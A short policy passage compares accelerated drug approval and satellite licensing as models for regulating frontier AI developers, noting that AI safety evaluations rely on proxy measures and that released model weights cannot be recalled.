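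Accelerated approval of drugs is a better model than satellite licensing for deciding what an AI developer should have to prove, but it relies on a kind of test that AI doesn't yet have. A confirmatory trial can measure whether patients live longer, whereas nobody knows which study would settle whether a frontier model is safe. Carpenter (2024) adds that the product itself is hard to define. Some confirmatory drug trials measure another early sign instead of survival, and AI evaluations mostly have the same weakness. For example, a model's score on a biology test is used to estimate the risk that someone will make a weapon with its help.

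Drug approval also shares two problems with satellite licensing. Patients who rely on a drug will oppose its withdrawal, as customers would oppose the loss of a satellite network. Trials also take years, during which a frontier developer would replace its model several times. Unlike a withdrawn drug, which pharmacies can return to the manufacturer, released model weights can't be recalled.
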